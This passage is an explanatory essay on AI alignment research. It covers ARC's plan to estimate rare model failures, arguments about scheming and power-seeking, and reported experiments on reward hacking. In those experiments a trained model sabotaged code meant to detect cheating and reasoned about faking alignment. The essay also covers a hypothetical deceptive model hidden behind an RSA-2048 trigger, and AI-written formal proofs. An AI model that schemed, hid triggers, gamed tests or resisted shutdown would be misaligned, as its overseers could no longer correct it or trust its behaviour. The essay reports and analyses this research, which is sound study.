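The weights of a finished network may not reveal the structure that an estimator needs. Obfuscation scrambles a program's code without changing what the program does. Most cryptographers believe a version is possible in which, if two programs have equal length and always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled forms apart. Winer writes that if someone could scramble a network's weights like this, standard analysis of the finished network "would be hopeless in the worst case". *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2022) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, without fresh test data, no efficient test can reliably distinguish an accurate model from one with serious hidden flaws.

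These worst-case results concern weights that someone has deliberately scrambled, and they don't show that ordinary training produces such weights. But ARC wants a method that would work even on a model that hides its reasoning, so it can't assume such weights won't occur.

One proposed way around this is to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms, just as someone who saw a lock's combination being set doesn't need to work it out from the finished lock. *Competing with sampling* includes a version of the Matching Sampling Principle based on this idea. Every training algorithm T should have an explaining algorithm E that observes T's random choices, produces π, and takes no more time than T, up to a constant factor. If E took exactly as long as T, running both would take twice as long as training alone.

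This version addresses the difficulty of finding an explanation, which the original principle leaves out. Under the original, every network has a good explanation, but developers can't use one they can't find. The Alignment Research Center had earlier argued that finding it might be feasible because training changes a network a little at a time. If each change requires an equally small change to the explanation, then searching for the new explanation should take no longer than searching for the new weights.

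The argument has a known gap, because an explanation can be much larger than the thing it explains. The rules of the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off, fit in about 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in its behaviour might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answered that such a pattern matters only if it appears often, and that a search running for about as long as the simulation should then find it. ARC called the resulting claim plausible but had no proof.

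### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. In posts published later in 2025, he put the chance that the full plan would work at about 0%, and said his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

Matolcsi's main worry was that he knew of no principled way to decide which facts about a model an explanation must account for and which it can take as given. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the model explains this further. ARC would have to accept it as a brute fact, or what Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But if ARC also accepted "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, the explanation would miss the kind of deception it was meant to expose.

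Trying to explain everything could also take far too much computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm rewarded for good explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before reaching anything related to deception. ARC would have to direct the search towards the facts that matter. This problem is called capacity allocation, and Matolcsi saw no solution to it.

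ARC's plan also requires access from the start of training. If a company were still building on a model it had first trained in 2024, ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch.

*Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi's post on that part of the plan, argues that even a good explanation of the model may not give a useful probability. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each of these three properties appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, 25 million times higher. ARC's example with three conditions avoided this problem by assuming independence, but in this case the correlation depends on what people write, so the network's weights may not contain it.

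A deceptive model could also pick a trigger that no realistic distribution would include. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the debate example. A distribution that guessed 1,024-bit primes at random would include one of these factors with a probability below 10^−300. Even a perfect estimate of the model's chance of failure would be too small to affect training. Hilton has suggested describing a distribution indirectly, such as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", even if no one can produce such an input. An indirect description might cover the RSA trigger too, but only if someone thought of that trigger in advance.

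Matolcsi also doubted that the method could ever answer the questions it would need to. One such question is how likely ChatGPT is to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you" when someone sends it ten random words. ChatGPT could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible. ARC usually answered that its estimates need only be as good as what "the model knows", but after more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what that meant.

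### ARC's replies

One ARC researcher replied that the research was best justified by a more limited goal, a formal theory of explanations that works convincingly on neural networks. After further discussion, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

In 2026 another researcher, who had recently returned to ARC, wrote that ARC's answers had become "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". ARC had dropped the idea that some facts about a computation could be brute facts. It had been prepared to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as one, and the researcher accepted that this had made it hard to avoid treating "the model tells the truth" the same way. ARC had also dropped capacity allocation. The explanation would now describe all the structure that training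 puts into a network, whether or not it is relevant to a particular question, and the estimator would work out unstructured details as needed.

ARC's new claims are much bolder. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single explanation of about the same size that lets an estimator answer typical questions about the network. For a chess model, the estimator should predict how much losing a queen lowers the model's chance of winning against a given opponent, and its prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing out games.

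ARC would accept facts without explanation only if they were about the data. It would learn simple regularities in what people write, such as "Obama" following "Barack", and derive the model's behaviour from them. It would not accept "the model always behaves well" in the same way, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. Winer adds that sampling is safe for learning about users' requests because they have not been optimised to fool anyone, whereas training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers. Correlations like the one between untrue and unkind prompts would have to be measured from data, so very rare combinations would still be hard to estimate.

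The returning researcher acknowledged that the changes made the plan look more ambitious and moved the difficulty to its earlier steps. The changes also make failure easier to recognise. If ARC can't explain networks that work entirely inside a well-defined system, such as a Python interpreter, it can no longer blame unexplainable facts about the world. Winer's nearer-term test is to find small examples where ARC can identify the structure in a network and turn it into useful advice. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example, and Winer writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

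## Arguments that dangerous goals are possible

Matolcsi describes a model that behaves well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048. Such a model could exist, but the example gives no reason to think that training would produce one. Many arguments for pessimism about AI likewise establish only that a system with dangerous goals is possible. Showing that gradient descent would produce one requires separate evidence.

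### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known of these arguments comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake.

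Bostrom argues against expecting machines to have human motives. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would share human tastes. An AI, he argues, could be stranger than any alien and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom also responds to people who expect a very intelligent system to work out what is right and then do it. He argues that even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational agent, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts.

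The thesis doesn't cover how likely any of these combinations is. Bostrom explains in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, would be easy in practice. Under the thesis, a benevolent superintelligence and one that counts sand are both possible. In the same paper, Bostrom does claim that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, but much less obvious for a language model trained on human writing, which is full of human concerns and rarely mentions counting sand.

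The claim that training is likely to produce harmful goals needs its own support. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, attributes a strong version of it to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares: AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The essay criticizes them for supporting this with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. Whether or not that criticism is fair, the orthogonality thesis can't show that training is likely to produce harmful goals.

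### Optimal policies and power

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and keeping their goals from being changed. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for Markov decision processes, the standard models of states and actions in reinforcement learning.

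Here, the power of a state means, roughly, how well an agent could do from that state on average across many possible reward functions. Suppose every state gives a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. If it can choose which of two states to settle in, it can expect 2/3, and with 99 to choose from, 0.99.

The main proof works by shuffling rewards among states. For example, a robot might either let itself be switched off or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms does in the other four. If staying on gave access to 1,000 lasting outcomes instead of two, being switched off would be best in one in every 1,001 assignments. Turner and colleagues conclude that, in many environments like this, most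 reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

The theorem covers exactly optimal policies in environments that have finitely many states and that the agent can observe fully. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. "Most" gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, but Turner and colleagues pointed out that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than pick them at random. They acknowledged that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, but expected the main conclusions to carry over. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the analysis to nearly optimal policies.

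By 2024 Alexander Turner, the lead author, was calling the theorem an irrelevant counting argument and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on proofs about power-seeking. He objected that reward in modern reinforcement learning controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, so a network that has received high reward need not have reward as its goal. He still worried about people who deliberately turn models into agents and give them large projects.

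Gradient descent can also reinforce only what a system does in training. Suppose that disabling an off switch takes 20 actions in the right order, with ten options at each step. A system acting at random would manage it about once in 10^20 attempts, so training would almost never reinforce it. A language model has already been trained on many stories about machines that resist being switched off, so it might try something similar early on. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these two systems, because it assumes a policy that is already optimal.

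### The malign universal prior

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, is used by an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the observations so far. The predictor gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight, regardless of how long the program takes to run. No computer can calculate the prior exactly.

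Christiano argued in 2016 that this predictor might be "malign", meaning that agents with their own aims could manipulate its predictions. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. A short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve.
3. They realise that someone elsewhere may be using the prior to make decisions, and that some part of their own universe serves as their program's output.
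4. They take control of that part and use it to make accurate predictions, which preserves their program's weight. When an important decision comes up, they change the prediction to suit themselves.

Xu estimates that a suitable universe based on the Game of Life would take about 16 bytes to specify, including a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. The observations behind an important decision might come to a million bytes, so any program that predicts them must already be long, and a simulated universe would add little to its length. Xu describes the argument as "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim", since one such universe would be enough.

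Finding and running these programs would take an extreme amount of computation. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 programs of 16 bytes, and the interesting ones would have to run until life evolved. A neural network does only a limited amount of computation for each prediction, which isn't enough to simulate a universe.

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist found a related problem with the argument. The simulated beings can't compute the universal prior either, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can therefore influence the ideal predictor, but they don't know what they want it to predict. They could study people who use a practical approximation, but a practical predictor would favour fast programs and ignore theirs, which has to run a universe before it predicts anything.

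A commenter replied that theorists often learn from idealised models and then correct for the differences, as they do with worst-case running times. Real learning algorithms also waste computation, which leaves room for a more efficient process with its own aims to develop inside them. nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations leave out what matters. For example, a model of airflow that ignores the thin layer of air next to a wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Christiano's argument has partly persuaded at least one sceptic, Cole Wyeth, who explains why in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

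John Maxwell had asked in 2020 how far such problems carry over to real systems. He was commenting on *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020), a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth that proposed looking for the hard parts of alignment by assuming unlimited data and computing power. Maxwell suggested that the key issue was whether the malign prior is an inevitable result of scaling up any algorithm or a quirk of one particular algorithm. Wentworth agreed that one algorithm's failure doesn't make a problem hard. A designer with unlimited computing power could use the universal prior but wouldn't have to, and if using something else solves the problem, the problem is easy.

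By that standard, the malign prior is so far only a warning about one design, which nobody can build. The commenter's worry about wasteful algorithms applies to neural networks, but supporting it requires evidence about which algorithms training produces in them, which the argument about simulated universes doesn't provide.

### Counting possible schemers

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined this worry as it applies to trained networks. He defined a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during each task. A model that isn't scheming has to want something close to that, such as gold coins or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because any of these could give it a reason to do well now and take power later. Many more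 goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good performance.

Carlsmith describes a strict counting argument, which concludes that training will probably select a schemer. He doesn't rely on it, because training may favour one kind of model over another. Similarly, Bob may have eaten Mexican food because he prefers it, even if his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version of the argument. Because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, he thinks the possibility deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid it, though he admits that this is "not especially principled". He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods.

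Carlsmith also compared the extra computation a schemer would need with the parameters it could save. A schemer could have any of many goals, so training could produce one with a simpler goal, but Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. A schemer also has to reason from its real goal to the conclusion that it should perform well. If that takes ten of the 10,000 steps that a network can do in sequence, it uses 0.1% of them, a share 1,000 times larger than the most a simpler goal could save in parameters. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and the share might be much smaller if the network could do the extra reasoning in parallel. Gradient descent also changes a network a little at a time, so it may be unable to reach a schemer through small steps that each improve the reward.

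Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning implies neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. A function that fits those examples can give any of 19,999 answers to each remaining pair. If training picked such a function at random, the chance of getting ten particular unseen sums right would be about 1 in 10^43, yet trained networks do generalise to new sums.

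Networks that fail to generalise exist too. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training by gradient descent still found a network that scored 98.5%, even though the bad networks were numerous and some were close to it.

Carlsmith answered that this doesn't settle much about scheming. If Bob plays golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn something about his hobbies but little about where he eats. To rule out schemers, someone would have to identify what training favours and show that schemers lack it. If training favours simplicity, it might even favour schemers.

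Evan Hubinger of Anthropic objected that Belrose and Pope had wrongly counted functions instead of programs. Many different programs can implement the same simple function, so counting programs, unlike counting functions, leads to the prediction that networks will generalise. He would also accept counting settings of a network's weights, but he said that nobody understands that space well enough to do it effectively. His objection defends counting in principle but does not supply an actual count.

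The result of a count depends on what you count. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint. A critic replied that friendly goals are rare in almost any reasonable space. The post's author called that a counting argument about counting arguments. Legs would also be rare among all the possible sets of DNA for animals as intelligent as a mouse, but evolution produces legs easily.

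A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gave more useful evidence from a 2023 experiment. An agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Training did produce an unintended goal, but it was a simple one that fitted the data, and moving the coin in about 2% of training episodes was enough to remove it. Another commenter pointed out that this agent could not have schemed, and that a capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so training would have nothing to correct.

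Belrose and Pope are right that the strict count fails, but refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare, so their estimate that its chance is perhaps 0.1% or less needs further support. They do give some reasons to expect scheming to be rare, but only briefly and without measurements. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

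### Measuring how often harmful goals arise

By 2025, researchers could train models under realistic conditions and count how often the models misbehaved. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, began with a pretrained Anthropic model and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick is to end a program early so that every test appears to have passed. The researchers then trained the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

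The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. After standard safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved on some agentic tasks.

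This is a much easier route to harmful behaviour than the ones in the theoretical arguments. Cheating earns reward immediately, so gradient descent can reinforce it from the first success, without a hidden long-term plan. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar progression, in which a model first exploits one weakness in how developers score it and then learns a more general habit of pursuing whatever scores well.

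Most of the wider misbehaviour was also easy to prevent. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before but otherwise misbehaved far less. The same reward could thus produce quite different models depending on one instruction, which nobody could have predicted by counting possible goals. The 12% is not a forecast for ordinary models, because the researchers gave the model ways to cheat and chose tasks where those worked.

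*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) tested which of two solutions training favours when a model is fine-tuned on harmful advice in a single field. The model could fit this data by giving bad advice only in that field or by becoming harmful in general. The general solution was more stable and fitted the data better for the same size of change to the model. To get the narrow one, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other fields. Fine-tuning favoured the more dangerous solution here for reasons related to the model's earlier training, not to the number of possible dangerous goals.

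*SchemeArena* (2026) distinguishes whether models can scheme from how often they do. It places five models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in simulated workplaces with files and tools, and varies the conditions one factor at a time. Some runs give the models guidance on how to scheme, while others leave them to come up with any scheming themselves. The benchmark also checks whether models that reason about scheming go on to do it, and whether they sometimes scheme without such reasoning. If a model schemes only with guidance, this shows that it can scheme, but not that it would do so unprompted.

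These rates apply only to the situations researchers test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that, after common fixes, a model can pass the usual tests but still show the broad misbehaviour when a prompt resembles its harmful training data.

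## Proving that software is safe

Researchers can measure misbehaviour only in the situations they test. With ordinary software, engineers can instead use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every input. They have long known that this is possible but seldom did it, mainly because the proofs took so much work. AI systems now write such proofs in very large quantities, so that objection is now much weaker.

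### A specification, a program, a proof and a checker

Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time. The specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, is that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. Testing can confirm this only for the values of n that someone tries. A proof can cover them all by showing that the running total after step i is always i(i + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when i and the total are both 0. If it is true after step i, the next step adds i + 1, and

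i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

so it is also true after step i + 1.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a checker confirms that every step follows from an allowed rule. The checker can be very small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to one with 300 lines of code, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

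A proof also depends on a model of the machine. The proof above assumes that whole numbers can be as large as necessary. A computer that stores them in 32 bits can't hold the result once n reaches 92,682, and typically gives a wrong answer from then on. The checker would still accept the proof, because it is correct for the machine it describes.

### Letting AI write the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that AI systems discover algorithms and write both the programs and the proofs. Secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. People would write the specifications, and they would have to trust the proof checker but not the AI, because even a superintelligence can't prove something false.

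They also argued that nothing weaker than a proof would be enough. A computer has finitely many states, so by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. The argument guarantees a proof for every safe system but doesn't limit its length. One valid proof checks every state, and a machine with only 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 of them.

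Finding a shorter proof means searching through candidates whose number grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to manage this by splitting proofs into parts. A search over 100 yes-or-no choices covers about 10^30 candidates, while two separate searches of 50 choices each would cover a total of about 2 × 10^15. They had reason to expect that proofs about programs would split this way, because good programmers build large programs out of small pieces and have an argument for why each piece works.

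Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, grouped this and similar proposals under one definition. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model

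The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification is that the AI never takes an action that may plausibly cause a person to be harmed. This requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which they concede are not easy to give in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them.

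### The price of seL4

The standard example of a verified program is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can access). Its developers proved that the code behaves exactly as specified. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

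*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains why larger programs could be even harder to verify. The seL4 proofs run to about 165,000 lines, or 19 for every line of the kernel, and one study of these and other large proofs suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. Changing a program also means updating its proofs, which took about a person-year when the developers added one feature to seL4. Critics had argued in 1979 that real programs change too often for anyone to keep verifying them.

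Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs for the seL4 kernel, finished proving the kernel correct on one widely used type of processor in April 2024. Proving that the kernel also stops programs from learning information without permission took until August 2026, and that result holds under a published list of assumptions.

Engineers had tried to avoid this work with automatic tools. Model checkers explore every state a system can reach, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components. Other tools take hints from a programmer and leave the rest to a solver, but Donaldson describes how renaming a variable can make a working proof fail. Amazon engineers found that this problem got worse as their code grew and eventually delayed releases. After about twelve years, Donaldson shifted most of his work to random testing, though he kept using formal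 methods on smaller problems.

### Objections to provable safety

Some critics doubted that the proposal was feasible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that any design for a provably safe general AI would be a fictitious machine that needed "infeasibly much computational resources". He added that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds liked formal verification but thought that many papers substantially over-claimed.

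In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be hard to get models and data about starting conditions accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machines that make DNA to refuse any design without a proof of safety. A checker can test such a proof only if someone has specified which molecules are dangerous to people in terms a computer can reason about. Biologists can't do this for molecules in general.

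Making proofs less laborious would address the complaint that seL4 took 20 person-years, but not Dickson's objection, which is about the statement to be proved. No method can verify every possible program, but this is less of an obstacle here than it sounds, because developers can choose to write programs that come with proofs.

### How proofs became cheap

In an early test, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert as "project manager". Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) forecast that AI would change the economics of verification. It wouldn't matter if a model made up nonsense, because the proof checker would reject it and the model would have to try again.

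In April 2026, *PROMISE* (2026) still described AI methods for generating proofs as far from ready for large projects. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave Claude Code whole lemmas and let it write complete proofs without prescribing a method. Donaldson traces the change to the leading models of late 2025. With their help, he made rapid progress on a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before.

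For comparison, mathematicians began a multi-year project in 2024 to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude completed such a proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The checker probably explains much of this speed. An AI can make thousands of bad attempts at a proof without anyone reading them, and a valid proof is easy to recognise. Developers looking for an honest reporter in the diamond vault example have no such test, because a reporter that simulates a person gives the same answers as an honest one in every case they can check.

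### The 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported the largest results so far for ordinary software. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs apply to the compiled code that a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

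The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of random inputs and looking for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. Claude proved that this program would exit normally on every input up to a certain size, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. In some cases it first had to fix bugs, including some that had gone undetected for years.

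EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the input size limit as 64 MB. An input of that size has over 500 million bits, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, and no amount of testing could cover a noticeable share of them.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. The seL4 development, including supporting material, came to about 200,000 lines, or 10,000 per person-year. At that pace, people would have needed 18,000 person-years to write as many lines as Claude did, though they would probably have found much shorter proofs.

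Claude also proved something weaker than the seL4 developers did, since a library for unpacking compressed files could never crash and still return the wrong file every time. The results cover only code that the 239 entry points reach, running as a single thread in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long, since eight days later Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers an x86 program running on Linux from start to finish.

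Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google soon proved more ambitious properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the main library behind the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without human help.

### Specifications

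The checker has verified the 6.5 million lines, so nobody has to read them. But the Signal proofs also depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, three times the length of the seL4 kernel, which the checker cannot verify. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro thought it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The Signal result suggests that even well-understood security properties take considerable work to specify for real software.

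AI can write specifications too, but a checker can't verify that they match what people meant. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. The model's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic an if-then statement with an impossible condition counts as true, so the translation was provable even though the original claim was false.

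Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer, but they cite several independent measurements. In one study, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, leading models wrote descriptions of real systems that scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how one database keeps its copies consistent, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which had little to do with that database.

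Others report the same difficulty. *LiveFMBench* (2026) found that AI systems still fail to produce correct specifications even when conditions are made as favourable as possible. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) says that the work of writing specifications still limits the use of verification, and that existing tools do little to test whether a specification captures the intended behaviour. Succinct, a cryptography company, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the part that people must trust was harder than getting the proofs. Reviewers did better when each formal statement was laid out to line up with its English version.

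The effort needed to write specifications has fallen less than the effort needed to write proofs, and the remaining work is largely careful reading by people who know what the software is for. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification and says that AI has made it mainstream, but still doesn't feel confident on hearing that someone has verified a system, because verified systems can have bugs.

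### The physical world and neural networks

The recent results all concern computers, which engineers design to follow written rules. A processor's manual describes what each instruction does, so people can turn it into a complete model. But the physical machine can still do things that the model leaves out. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists such attacks among the things the Signal proofs don't cover, along with group chats, key generation and the phone apps. DNA and human behaviour have no such manual, and none of the 2026 results addresses Dickson's objection.

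Engineers can describe exactly how a neural network multiplies and adds its numbers, and could prove that the software does this correctly, but that proof would not show whether the network gives honest answers. Tegmark and Omohundro thought language models were "far too messy" to verify easily, and proposed using AI to convert what a network has learned into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a case where this worked. A network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned its algorithm into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training.

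Tegmark called this a toy example. Doing the same for a language model would require a full explanation of how the model works, which interpretability researchers have struggled to find. Even on a one-layer network, Gross and colleagues lost much of the provable accuracy. Faster proof-writing could help test a proposed explanation, but someone or something would still have to find the explanation first.

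Developers can already use verification on the software around a model. Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to build verified infrastructure for running language models. If it succeeds, attackers trying to steal a model would have fewer bugs to exploit, and a misbehaving model would have fewer ways to break out of the computer it runs on. The model could still write harmful code for a user who asked for it, or persuade someone to let it out, unless the specification ruled out these actions in terms a checker could test.

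## Proofs that alignment is intractable

A proof checker can confirm that a particular program meets a particular specification, but several theorists have proved that no procedure can determine for every AI system whether it is safe, or that none can do so efficiently. Some of them conclude that alignment is hopeless. Whether that follows depends on which systems, inputs and specifications each theorem covers.

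### Checking a system on every input

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five arguments that machine learning cannot produce AI that is both safe and highly capable. The most precise one concerns how hard it is to check that a system is safe. Given a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, one can build a system that takes a setting of those variables as input and acts safely if the formula is true under that setting and unsafely if it is false. The system is then safe on every input exactly when the formula is true under every setting.

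Deciding whether a Boolean formula is always true is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check. Here, that evidence is a set of values for the variables that makes the formula false. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can verify every system in a class that includes all such formulas.

Yao adds that the result still holds if people tolerate a few failures, and expects society to demand failure rates of one in a billion or lower. But the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m, because a formula that is false under just one setting gives a failure rate of 2^−m. One in a billion is below that limit only if m is 29 or less. Such a system has at most 537 million inputs, which a computer that checks a billion a second can test in about half a second. For larger m, the theorem doesn't apply at that tolerance, and about three billion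 random tests have a 95% chance of catching a system that fails more than once in a billion inputs. The range that the proof covers shrinks as m grows, so the proof doesn't support Yao's claim that one in a billion is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

The theorem matters mainly to people who need a guarantee of no failures at all. Yao argues that everyone should want one, because a capable system with bad aims will search for the rare inputs that tests miss. But that search is hard too, because a method that quickly found a failure whenever one existed could also quickly verify that a system has none, which the theorem rules out if P and NP differ. The greater danger is a failure whose trigger someone already knows, as with the model that fails only when given the prime factors of RSA-2048.

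Yao also argues that safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume among all possible settings, so training would almost certainly miss them. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε, and claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε. That is false for any network whose margin is above ε, since by continuity every small enough change leaves it above ε. In Yao's simulation, which used a looser standard of safety, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies met that standard.

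### Arbitrary programs and systems that rewrite themselves

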